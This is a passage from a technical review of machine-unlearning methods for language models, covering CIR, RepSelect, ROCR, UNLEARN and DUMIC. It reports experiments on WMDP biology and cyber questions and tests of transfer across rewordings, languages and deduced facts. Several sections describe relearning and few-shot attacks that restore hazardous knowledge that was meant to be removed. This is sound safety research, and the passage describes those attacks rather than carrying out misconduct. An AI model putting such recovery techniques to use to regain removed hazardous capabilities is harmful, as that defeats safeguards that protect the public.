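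## Can an edit be confined to what is specific to the targeted facts?

Shielding activations protects only text that resembles the shielded examples. Another way to limit collateral damage is to remove from the forget gradient whatever the targeted fact shares with other facts.

### How much one fact shares with others

The shared part can be large. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) computed the gradient for making "Paris" less likely in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", using a Llama model with one billion weights. They did the same for other sentences and measured each gradient's cosine similarity to the first.

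| Other sentence | Overlap with the update for France |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The French fact in German | 54% |
| The French fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The French fact in Russian | 16% |
| The French fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| What water, salt and diamond contain | 7–10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

No training took place, so these figures are first-order predictions. If the two gradients have the same length, a small step that lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.01 also lowers that of "Madrid" by about 0.0084.

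Because the gradient for one token is the outer product of an output gradient $g$ and an activation $a$, the cosine between two such gradients is the product of the separate cosines:

$$\cos(g\,a^{\top},\,g'a'^{\top}) = \cos(g,g')\,\cos(a,a').$$

Just before the answer, the activations for the sentences about France and Spain look very similar, and the output gradients somewhat less so. Cosines of 0.95 for the activations and 0.88 for the output gradients would give an overlap of 0.84. Most of what the activation represents at that point is general, so a step can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the model's representation of the word "capital", or its prediction that an answer follows "is". Either change affects "Madrid" too.

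Sondej and Yang attribute the German and Spanish overlaps to words that resemble the English ones, such as "ist" and "es". That can't be the whole explanation, because the Portuguese sentence shares "capital" and "Paris" with the English one but hardly overlaps. The measurements cover one fact in one small model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other facts or models.

### Blocking rows and columns instead of weights

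One remedy is to identify the weights that matter for a neighbouring fact and leave them unchanged, much as SAGO decides weight by weight. Sondej and Yang tested this on the sentence about France. They measured transfer as the update's effect on a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris", and disruption as its effect on the sentence about Spain. They used a third sentence, about Italy's capital, to predict where the disruption would occur. Blocking individual weights based on the sentence about Italy left disruption at 33% of transfer, while blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix reduced it to 5%.

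Masking whole rows and columns works better than masking individual weights because a large entry in the activation affects a whole column of the gradient, and a large entry in the output gradient affects a whole row. The sentences about Italy and Spain disturb many of the same rows and columns, but not exactly the same weights within them, so masking individual weights misses much of the damage. Masking a column means setting one entry of the activation to zero, which takes less memory than storing a mask for every weight.

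Sondej and colleagues later cited this comparison as evidence that filtering activations is more selective than projecting weight gradients, as GU does. The comparison doesn't show this, because it used one sentence and a weight-by-weight mask, whereas GU projects the gradient as a vector. The control sentence was also almost identical in form to the one it was meant to protect.

### CIR removes the common directions

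Setting single entries to zero is still crude, because one entry of an activation usually helps to represent several unrelated things. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) removes directions instead. In its first pass through the forget set, it makes no updates and only records each token's activation entering each MLP matrix and the matrix's output gradient. It then computes the mean and top principal components, separately for activations and output gradients. In later passes, it removes those directions from each new activation and output gradient before multiplying the two to form the update.

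Let $m$ be the mean activation scaled to length 1 and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ the principal components. Then

$$a' = a-(a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad \hat a = a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i ,$$

and the same formula turns $g$ into $\hat g$. With a learning rate $\eta$, the weight update is $-\eta\sum_t \hat g_t\,\hat a_t^{\top}$. Because the components drift during training, CIR recomputes them after every pass.

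Suppose the mean lies along the first coordinate and the only principal component along the second. The targeted fact has the activation $(10,3,1)$ and a neighbouring fact has $(10,3,0)$. Without the filter, the update changes the target's and the neighbour's outputs in the ratio 110 to 109. The filter reduces the target's activation to $(0,0,1)$. The update then does not change the neighbour's output, but it moves the target's output only 1/110 as far, so the step has to be much longer.

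Sondej and Yang removed 24 activation components and 36 gradient components. Any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well, while removing only the mean worked poorly. The published formula has a small flaw, because principal components of centred data need not be perpendicular to the mean, and removing them after the mean can bring part of it back. OrthoGrad avoids this problem with its QR decomposition.

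The method assumes that whatever is common in the forget text is irrelevant to the target. This assumption is reasonable for isolated facts, but Sondej and Yang expect it to fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the representations behind a tendency may be common across many texts.

### The loss on MLP outputs

CIR can filter the gradient of any forget loss. Sondej and Yang began with losses on the model's output words, and the best of these lowered the raw score of each correct token until it reached zero. The model stopped producing the hazardous answers but could still pick them out in multiple-choice questions, probably because choosing a letter doesn't require the model to produce the words whose scores training lowered. Losses on intermediate activations removed both recall and recognition.

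Their final loss compares an MLP's output $o$ with its original output $o^0$ for the same token:

$$L_f = \operatorname{mean}\ \frac{\max(0,\ o\cdot o^0)}{n^2},$$

where $n$ is the average length of the original outputs in that layer. Dividing by $n^2$ stops the later layers, whose outputs are longer, from dominating. The loss skips the marker at the start of every text, since changing the activation there would disturb all text. The retain loss is the same as for circuit breakers.

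Circuit breakers minimise a cosine instead, which training can lower without removing anything. For example, adding the long perpendicular vector $(-40,30)$ to an original output of $(3,4)$ lowers the cosine between the original and new outputs from 1 to 0.10, although the original vector is still there in full. The inner product stays at 25, so this addition doesn't lower the new loss. In the experiments, the new loss disrupted the model much less than the cosine loss did for the same amount of forgetting.

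Circuit breakers also apply their loss to the residual stream, not to the MLP outputs. Sondej and Yang compared the options on layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, without a retain loss. After a relearning test, accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions was 57.2% with the circuit breakers' loss alone, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% with CIR and the MLP loss. Adding CIR accounted for about two thirds of the total drop in accuracy.

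### CIR's results on WMDP

For the main comparison, Sondej and Yang kept only questions that had short answers and that Llama-3.1-8B answered better than chance. This left 112 biology and 165 cyber questions for the final test, and the forget set contained three short generated sentences for each question. In the relearning test, they trained the model on 80% of the facts and measured its accuracy on the other 20%.

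Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the model's loss on encyclopedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, neither gradient difference nor circuit breakers lowered accuracy by more than about a point, so they allowed both baselines a rise of 3%. CIR still lowered accuracy after relearning by 80 times as much as the better baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cyber. Their earlier NeurIPS abstract reported ratios of 30 and 6. These ratios are unstable because the baselines lowered accuracy so little. For example, a drop of 32 points is 80 times a drop of 0.4 points but 32 times a drop of 1 point.

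*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* repeated the test, and its accuracies are easier to interpret. With the MLP loss, adding CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7% on biology and from 55.8% to 37.2% on cyber, while MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. With RMU's loss, CIR lowered the same scores by only two to four points, although it prevented most of the damage to MMLU. Durable forgetting therefore depends on the choice of loss as well as on filtering the update.

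Some of the recovery on cyber questions may come from guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which further training raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. CIR takes about four minutes to process the 112 biology facts.

### Forgetting beyond 0.1% disruption

Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% limit based on an earlier experiment. They ran 50 variants of CIR on the cyber questions and recorded the accuracy each had reached when its retain loss passed 100.1% of the starting value. They then continued unlearning past that point and gave every model the same relearning test. Relearning usually reversed the forgetting that came after the threshold, but accuracy recovered at most to about the recorded level, so the earlier forgetting lasted.

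Their explanation is that an edit which raises the retain loss has damaged general representations. The model also needs these representations to predict the text used for further training, so the training repairs them and the removed facts return. This could explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%, saw so much recovery.

The threshold is somewhat tentative, because Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, and all 50 runs used one model, one dataset and versions of one method. A follow-up fits the pattern. When they let CIR raise the loss by 1% instead of 0.1%, accuracy after relearning barely improved. The probability of generating the hazardous answers kept falling during that run, so unlearning had not stopped.

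### How RepSelect differs from CIR

RepSelect, which the EACL 2027 conference accepted, develops CIR into a single update. It adds up the forget gradient over the whole forget set and decomposes the resulting matrix for each MLP layer by singular value decomposition:

$$G=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each vector $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's inputs, each $u_i$ is a direction in its outputs, and the singular value $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of the pair. The decomposition replaces CIR's separate records of activations and output gradients. The 50 strongest input directions overlapped by 65% with the directions from a principal component analysis of the activations.

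RepSelect then damps the strongest directions instead of deleting them. With $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest of the top $k=512$ singular values, the filtered activation is

$$\hat a = a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i ,$$

which multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$. RepSelect treats the output gradients in the same way, by applying both filters directly to $G$. If the top singular values are 10, 5 and 1, filtering one side turns all three into 1. Filtering both sides turns them into 0.1, 0.2 and 1, which reverses their order. Directions beyond the top 512 stay as they were, and since they were weaker to begin with, the update ends up strongest around the lower end of the damped range.

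Before computing the gradient, RepSelect trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Otherwise, a model that rarely gives abusive answers may not activate the representations that produce them, and the edit would then change harmless ones instead. Sondej and colleagues found that leaving out the adapter made no difference on WMDP, where the model shows its knowledge by default, but reduced the improvement by between 14% and 66% on the other three datasets.

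The method takes only one step. Its forget loss is the negated training loss, as in gradient ascent, but the loss can't diverge in a single step. Repeating the step made training unstable, and switching to NPO's loss to stabilise training gave no consistent gain. With longer runs, the model forgot more at first but relearned the knowledge more easily. Since the update is computed only once, a developer can store it and apply it at several strengths without retraining.

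### Deriving the better variant

The version in the main experiments uses only the forget set. Sondej and colleagues now recommend computing the singular values from the retain gradient and dividing by their squares, because of a trade-off between forgetting and second-order damage. Second-order damage is what remains when an update is perpendicular to the retain gradient.

Let $F$ be the forget gradient for one weight matrix. To first order, an update $\Delta W$ changes the forget loss by the inner product $\langle F,\Delta W\rangle$. If the retain gradient is close to zero, the retain loss rises by about

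$$\tfrac12\,\langle \Delta W,\ \Sigma_g\,\Delta W\,\Sigma_a\rangle ,$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the average of $aa^{\top}$ over retained text and $\Sigma_g$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$. This is a common approximation to the curvature that treats activations and output gradients as independent. To get the most forgetting for a given amount of damage, minimise the first expression plus a multiple $\mu$ of the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

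$$F+\mu\,\Sigma_g\,\Delta W\,\Sigma_a=0, \qquad \Delta W=-\frac1\mu\,\Sigma_g^{-1}F\,\Sigma_a^{-1}.$$

The inverses divide each component of the forget gradient by how strongly retained text uses that direction.

Suppose two directions have forget slopes of 4 and 1 and retain curvatures of 8 and 0.5. The best step is proportional to each slope divided by its curvature, which gives $(4/8, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2)$. This step lowers the forget loss by 4 and raises the retain loss by $\tfrac12(8\times0.25+0.5\times4)=2$. A step along the plain gradient $(4,1)$, shortened to raise the retain loss by the same amount, lowers the forget loss by only 3.

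The squared singular values of the retain gradient $G_r$ approximate the variances in the formula if the output gradients of different tokens point in unrelated directions and have similar lengths. These squares are the eigenvalues of $G_r^{\top}G_r$, and under those conditions the cross terms in $G_r^{\top}G_r$ largely cancel, leaving a matrix proportional to $\Sigma_a$.

In the ablations, this variant was best or close to best for every model and dataset. When the task was to remove knowledge of real people from Qwen3.5-9B, the answer probability after relearning was 23.8%, compared with 37.5% when the same squared rule used the forget set. On WMDP, the two variants were within a point of each other.

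The derivation covers damage to retained text but not further training. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) derive essentially the same update, measuring damage by how much the model's predictions on retained text change. Their method, K-FADE, also preserves general ability well, but fine-tuning still weakens the forgetting, so a good trade-off between forgetting and retain loss doesn't guarantee durability. They suggest reapplying the stored update after each round of fine-tuning, which helps a company that controls the model but not one that has released the weights.

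### RepSelect's results

Sondej and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which activates only part of its network for each token. The five datasets covered biology and cyber questions from WMDP, ten famous people from RWKU, and the tendencies to give abusive answers about animals and to flatter the user. Every method had the same disruption budget, a KL divergence of 0.01 from the original model's predictions on 128 encyclopedia passages. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

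The relearning test trained each edited model for ten passes on related examples and recorded the worst result on held-out ones. The main measure was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of the known answer. Each method's drop in this measure was relative to the original model after the same further training. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's drop was 4 to 40 times that of the best baseline, with a median of 10.

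The table gives the biology results for Llama-3.1-8B. NPO was the best baseline on both measures taken after relearning.

| Measure (%) | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability before relearning | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Answer probability after relearning | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Word overlap of generated answers after relearning | 28.3 | 25.2 | 16.9 |

After relearning, RepSelect's drop in answer probability was 13 points and NPO's was 2, a ratio of 6.5. For generated answers, the ratio was just under 4. Editing the three models to forget either biology or abusive answers lowered their MMLU accuracy by at most half a point. Training on unrelated text, or on biology text outside the forget set, raised RepSelect's answer probability by no more than 0.1 points, and rounding the weights didn't raise it.

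The ratios make the results for tendencies look much stronger than they are. After further training, the edited Llama model gave held-out abusive answers an average token probability of 17.8%, compared with 15.6% for the original model before any further training. RepSelect made the retrained model somewhat less abusive than the original would have become with the same training, but it didn't stop the tendency from returning. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token leaves only 0.1% of the original probability over a 50-token answer. That is true of one exact wording, but the model could give many other abusive answers.

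RepSelect's results at looser disruption budgets suggest that the 0.1% threshold describes the CIR runs and isn't a general law, although the two experiments measure disruption and forgetting differently. As the budget rose from 0.003 to 0.3, RepSelect's answer probability after relearning fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, so some of the forgetting at higher disruption lasted. But at the loosest budget, MMLU accuracy had fallen from 71% to 49%.

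Sondej and colleagues also attacked the models by adding five related examples to the prompt. This brought NPO's score on biology back to 51.1%, almost the original model's 51.7%, while RepSelect's stayed at 0.1%. The paper calls this score accuracy in one place and answer probability in another. If it is accuracy on four-choice questions, 0.1% is far below chance and may mean that the model no longer gives a valid option. They also tested an attack in which the adversary knows how RepSelect works and adapts the further training to it. This recovered less than ordinary further training did, with an answer probability of 2.3% against 3.3%, though a better adaptation might recover more.

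The researchers tuned every method over 30 settings to minimise the score they report, which makes all of them look better than they are. RepSelect's lead was at least as clear when they compared median settings, so the tuning doesn't explain that lead. Sondej and colleagues gave the range as 4 to 50 times in an earlier abstract, which covered two kinds of target and four models.

The choice of baselines is a bigger limitation. None of the five (gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL) uses projection. The paper cites GU and KUDA but doesn't test them in this comparison, and it doesn't mention FALCON. The results therefore don't show whether RepSelect outlasts methods that project away from retained knowledge.

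### Are the low-variance directions specific to the target?

Sondej and colleagues attribute these results to which directions the edit affects. They think the directions along which forget text varies most represent general content shared with retained text, while the low-variance directions are specific to the forget set. Their measurements, from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B with biology text, don't support the claim about low-variance directions. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

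| Directions, ranked by forget variance | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 |

If "specific" means that forget text uses a direction more than retained text does, the top directions are the most specific. The ratio also falls in Qwen3.5-9B, from 3.6 to 1.3. The paper also reports that in three smaller or older models, forget passages activated the high-variance directions more strongly than retained passages did, and the low-variance directions less strongly. It illustrates the low-variance directions with forget passages about narrow technical details, but the ranking included only forget passages, so the examples can't show whether retained text uses those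 directions too.

The paper's argument for low disruption has the same problem. It depends on retained activations lying mostly in the damped directions, so that an edit elsewhere hardly affects them. But the top 400 directions contain only 28% of retain variance. The share in the top 50 alone is 36.4% according to the main text, but at most 14.4% according to the table. The 36.4% appears to be a share of the variance within the 400 directions analysed.

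Damping the top directions can still be right. In the trade-off derived above, a direction with forget slope $f$ and retain curvature $c$ contributes $f^2/c$ to the best achievable result. If we ignore the output gradients and assume, as a rough guide, that $f^2$ is proportional to forget variance and $c$ to retain variance, each direction's contribution is the ratio in the last column. A direction in the top ten contributes about three times as much as one ranked 301 to 400, but the second group has ten times as many directions, so its total contribution is over three times as large.

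The best step along each direction is $f/c$. With the variances in the table, this step is about twice as long for a direction in the 301–400 group as for one in the top ten, whereas the plain gradient moves six times as far along the top ones. Low-variance directions therefore matter because they are numerous and a change along each one does little harm, even though each is less specific to the target. On this reasoning, an edit should damp the top directions without deleting them and use retained text to set the amount of damping, as the recommended variant does.

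Models seem to keep isolated facts in weight directions with low loss curvature on general text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) ranked weight directions by their curvature on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text, without a forget set. Removing the low-curvature directions from a seven-billion-weight model suppressed its recitation of memorised passages. It also harmed factual recall and arithmetic, but not the ability to find facts in a supplied text or to reason logically. Facts worth keeping occupy these directions too, so the forget gradient is still needed to identify the targeted facts.

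### Why the forgetting lasts

The evidence for durability comes from a separate experiment in which Sondej and colleagues restricted the update to one band of directions at a time. Updates to lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting, and the model recovered less in the relearning test. For abusive answers in Qwen3.5-9B, updates to higher-variance bands caused more forgetting at first, but relearning reversed more of it. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole methods, because only the location of the edit changed.

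They also compared the edits with the changes that further training makes. Within the 400 directions analysed, the top 50 held 34% of the change from further training, 33% to 41% of the change from the baselines, and about 6% of the change from RepSelect. RepSelect's low share follows from its design, so the result confirms that the filter works but doesn't show that the filter causes the edits' durability.

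A theorem in the paper bounds how much further training can overlap with the edit, but it assumes that this training moves the weights in proportion to the original forget gradient. The gradient is different after an edit. The model does badly on the forgotten text because of the changes RepSelect made, so further training may reverse them. It could also restore an answer through other directions, leaving the edit in place.

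*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on specificity. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, further training for $T$ steps of size $\eta$ leaves about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of the original change. With $\eta T=0.3$, about 5% of the change remains where the curvature is 10, and 97% where it is 0.1. CIR filters out the common activations and output gradients, which tends to place its edit where the curvature is low. The paper also reports that the resulting changes in the model's activations still fall mostly along high-variance directions. This fits the curvature explanation better than the idea that CIR changes only what is specific to the target.

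If curvature is the reason, further training undoes the more durable changes too, but more slowly. In this simplified model, undoing a change to the same degree takes 100 times as many steps along the low-curvature direction as along the high-curvature one. Forgetting that survives ten passes of further training could still fade under a much longer run.

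## Does forgetting reach rewordings, other languages and related facts?

An edit confined to one fact should remove it however someone asks for it and leave the surrounding facts alone. Transfer is forgetting in forms that training didn't use. Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge that the model should have kept. Testing only for collateral damage can make an edit that blocks a single sentence look successful, and testing only for transfer can do the same for an edit that wrecks the model.

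### One fact and its relatives

Suppose a model has learned that Ines Falk, an invented novelist, grew up in Turin with a brother called Jonas. A developer wants the model to forget which city she grew up in, and trains it only on the question in the first row.

| Test | Example | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | Where did Ines Falk grow up? | Forgotten |
| Paraphrase | Which city was Ines Falk's childhood home? | Forgotten |
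| Other format | Did Ines Falk grow up in Turin, Milan, Genoa or Rome? | A guess |
| Translation | ¿Dónde creció Ines Falk? | Forgotten |
| Inverse | Which novelist called Falk grew up in Turin? | Forgotten |
| Two-step question | Which river runs through the city where Ines Falk grew up? | Forgotten |
| Deduction | Who grew up with Ines Falk? Where did Jonas Falk grow up? | At least one forgotten |
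| Neighbour | Which river runs through Turin? What was Ines Falk's first novel? | Kept |

The deduction row uses where Jonas grew up, a neighbouring fact that one would normally keep. Combined with another fact, however, it can be used to deduce the deleted one.

RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, covers the most rows of any benchmark in this section. Its nine kinds of adversarial prompt include reversed questions, synonyms, multiple choice and three other languages. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) adds questions that require one further step of reasoning. A light rewording is a weak test of forgetting, so *SAUL* (2026) rewrites each TOFU question to keep the same answer but share no more than three consecutive words with the original.

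### Rewordings and question formats

Li and colleagues trained RMU on papers and tested it with multiple-choice questions, so its standard results show some transfer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also tested open questions, using a judge to decide whether a model's free answers still implied the correct one. By this measure, NPO and similar methods kept almost none of the target information, while RMU and circuit breakers kept an intermediate amount. On knowledge the models were meant to retain, NPO matched the activation methods in multiple choice but did much worse on open questions. Multiple-choice tests therefore overstate how much RMU forgets and how much NPO retains.

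Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight methods on Llama-3-8B, including RMU and circuit breakers. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and wrote new multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles on those topics and related ones. Accuracy fell much less on the new questions than on the WMDP questions, even on the same topics. They conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings, but that doesn't fit RMU as Li and colleagues designed it, because its training text excludes the WMDP questions. The new questions also ask about different facts, mostly encyclopedic ones, so the gap may come from which facts were in the papers used as forgetting data, rather than from the wording of the questions.

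A cleaner comparison tests the same knowledge in different formats. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) does this for 200 famous people. Its multiple-choice questions match the fill-in-the-blank ones, and in its spelling task the model gives the answers to the direct questions one character at a time. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B, as a percentage of its original value. The last column covers people and facts the model should have kept.

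| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Retained, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 49 | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| NPO | 47 | 53 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| Refusal training | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| ROCR | 71 | 60 | 25 | 29 | 3 |

Refusal training transfers worst, since the model declines many direct questions that it should answer, yet its multiple-choice answers barely change. Part of the gap between formats arises because a model that guesses among four options still gives the right one a probability of 25%. The original probability was 71%, so complete forgetting would be a relative fall of 65%, not 100%. Gradient ascent achieved about a third of that.

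ROCR, Ye and colleagues' own method, combines an activation edit with projection. It averages the activation $k$ that enters an MLP's last matrix at the end of a person's name, over five sentences. It then edits the matrix so that the name produces the representation of somebody else. In their example, the model treats Stephen King as Donald Trump. Let $R$ be the change in output that this requires, and $P$ the projection away from activations on 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The paper's formula for the edit simplifies to

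$$\Delta W = \frac{R\,(Pk)^{\top}}{1+s}, \qquad s=\lVert Pk\rVert^2 ,$$

so the output for the name moves by a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the intended change. If the unprotected part of $k$ has a squared length of 4, the edit goes 80% of the way. If it is 0.25, the edit goes only 20% of the way.

Because ROCR's edit acts on the name, the form of the rest of the question matters less. Forgetting still depends on the question format, though, and ROCR's multiple-choice probability was still 54%. A question that describes the person without the name might also bypass the edit. ROCR's lead was less clear on Mistral-7B, where NPO caused more forgetting on fill-in-the-blank questions and far more on spelled-out answers. However, NPO damaged the spelled-out answers it was meant to retain almost as badly as those it was meant to remove.

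*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same weakness with scientific claims. Every method produced many errors on the questions used for unlearning and far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims.

How researchers score these tests also matters. For RWKU, Sondej and colleagues measured RepSelect's durability on 164 fill-in-the-blank probes, the format closest to the training passages, so the result provides little evidence about transfer. Multiple-choice questions can be scored by the most probable answer letter or the most probable answer text, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that this choice can reverse the conclusion of a recovery test. None of these format comparisons include GRU or GU, the main gradient-projection methods.

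### Other languages

The evidence on other languages comes mainly from UNLEARN, a projection method that works on weights instead of gradients. It trains a low-rank matrix $T$ for each layer to capture the forget set, then removes the components of $T$ that overlap with matrices trained on related material. Subtracting the result, $T'$, from the model's weights should delete only what is unique to the target. In practice, UNLEARN subtracts a mixture of $T'$ and $T$, which can strengthen forgetting but protects related knowledge less.

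In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and also wrote the Chinese and Hindi versions in Latin letters. They made each model forget 20 authors in one language and questioned it in the others. They counted a p-value above 0.1 on TOFU's forget-quality test as a pass.

Of the seven methods compared, only UNLEARN passed even when training and testing were both in English. When Llama-3-8B was trained to forget in English and tested in Spanish, UNLEARN's p-value was 0.20, compared with about $10^{-12}$ for FLAT, the next best method in English. The comparison included NPO and gradient difference but not RMU or any other activation-based method.

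*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, October 2026) reports UNLEARN's results for each pair of languages. The table gives the p-values for Llama-3-8B.

| Language of unlearning | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | <0.001 | 0.035 |
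| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | <0.001 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

Forgetting transferred among the three European languages, but transfer between them and Hindi in its own script fell short of the pass mark. Even so, unlearning in English raised the p-value in Hindi from about $10^{-16}$ to 0.04, so much of the forgetting did transfer. Poor translations are unlikely to explain the failures, since bilingual reviewers accepted at least 93% of the sampled questions in every language.

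Loss of utility spread between languages more easily than forgetting did. Unlearning in English lowered utility by 3% in English, 14% in Spanish and 31% in Hindi. Unlearning in Hindi lowered it by 6% in Hindi and 31% in English, where the model still failed the forgetting test.

The October paper uses these results to distinguish "behavioral forgetting", where a model appears to forget on one set of questions, from the inaccessibility that privacy requires. Lizzo and Heck argue that a benchmark should test the original questions, then translations and other rewordings, and finally deliberate attempts at recovery. They accept that no such test can certify deletion. One counterexample is enough to support their argument, and the Hindi results provide it. But the experiments come from the January study, so the October paper adds no independent evidence about how often forgetting fails to transfer.

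Lizzo and Heck also looked for the reason. The matrices that UNLEARN learned for different languages overlapped heavily, so the researchers split the matrices into a subspace common to all the languages and a remainder for each one. Removing the common subspace caused forgetting in every language with little loss of utility. Removing one language's remainder caused forgetting almost only in that language. These results are stronger evidence than the overlap alone because they show the effect of changing the model. They also suggest that adding translations to the forget set is a simple way to improve forgetting. Unlearning in all the other languages together gave better forgetting in the one left out, whichever language that was.

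*QR-Erase* (2026), a second subspace method, gives similar results. It finds its subspace with a QR decomposition and nearly matches a version based on singular value decomposition across the same languages. Restricting the edit to selected layers improved both versions. All of this work uses TOFU's inserted facts, so the results may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

### Facts that follow from others

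Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call forgetting "deep" if nobody can deduce the target from what the model still knows. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts it lost and $\Omega$ the set of everything that follows from given facts under a list of rules. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ then requires

$$k \notin \Omega(K\setminus U).$$

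For the Falks, losing either of two minimal sets of facts achieves this. One set is Ines's city and Jonas's city, and the other is Ines's city and the fact that she and Jonas grew up together. Wu and colleagues' recall score is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever set gives the higher score. A model that loses only Ines's city scores one half, although her city can still be deduced from the other two facts. Their accuracy score is the share of all other facts that the model retains.

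Researchers fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". They then removed one relationship at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target itself with little damage, but no method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest, with 75% recall at 80% accuracy. When recall was at least 80%, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts in the two Llama models but only about 60% of the family relationships, which resemble the target more. The study covered gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that subtract the effect of extra training on the target, none of which edits activations or projects gradients.

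*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC, a method for choosing which supporting facts to delete. DUMIC searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. It asks the model about each person or thing in turn, and also checks the model's intermediate activations for names that don't appear in the model's answers. Checking the activations raised the share of targets for which DUMIC found at least one chain from 76% to 93% in Gemma4-31B.

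DUMIC then finds the set of facts whose deletion breaks every chain with the smallest total penalty, where each fact's penalty rises with the model's confidence in it. If the model's confidence is 90% for where Jonas grew up and 60% for the siblings having grown up together, DUMIC deletes the second fact.

The test used 100 facts about Harry Potter characters. The table gives the results for NPO with a retain loss. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong, and partly broken if the model's confidence falls. "Neighbours" is the share of answers to nearby questions that stayed the same.

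| Facts to forget | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Neighbours | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

DUMIC kept most of the benefit on Qwen with a modest downside, but only a third of it on Gemma. The experiments used five forget losses of the gradient-ascent and NPO type, so they too did not test activation editing or gradient projection.

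Removing only the targets already broke about half of the chains, even though the edit didn't target them. Some of this is probably collateral damage to supporting facts. Some may also come from the choice of targets, because Wang and colleagues picked the 100 facts with the most chains, and one target may well support another. The score also doesn't test whether the model can reason its way to the answer. *Breaking Chains* (2024) tests this by removing facts about Elon Musk and then asking questions such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. In its preliminary tests, existing methods struggled to make the model forget such two-step answers.

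### Damage to neighbours

For RWKU's neighbour probes, Jin and colleagues chose popular subjects linked from each famous person's Wikipedia page that are closely related to the person but separate. A model made to forget Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

The table shows how much the wording of Llama-3-8B's answers overlaps with the correct answers, averaged over 100 people whom the model was made to forget one at a time. RepE, the activation method, compares the activations that "expert" and "novice" prompts produce, and steers the model towards the novice ones while it answers.

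| Method | Fill in the blank ↓ | Direct questions ↓ | Adversarial prompts ↓ | Neighbours ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| RepE | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

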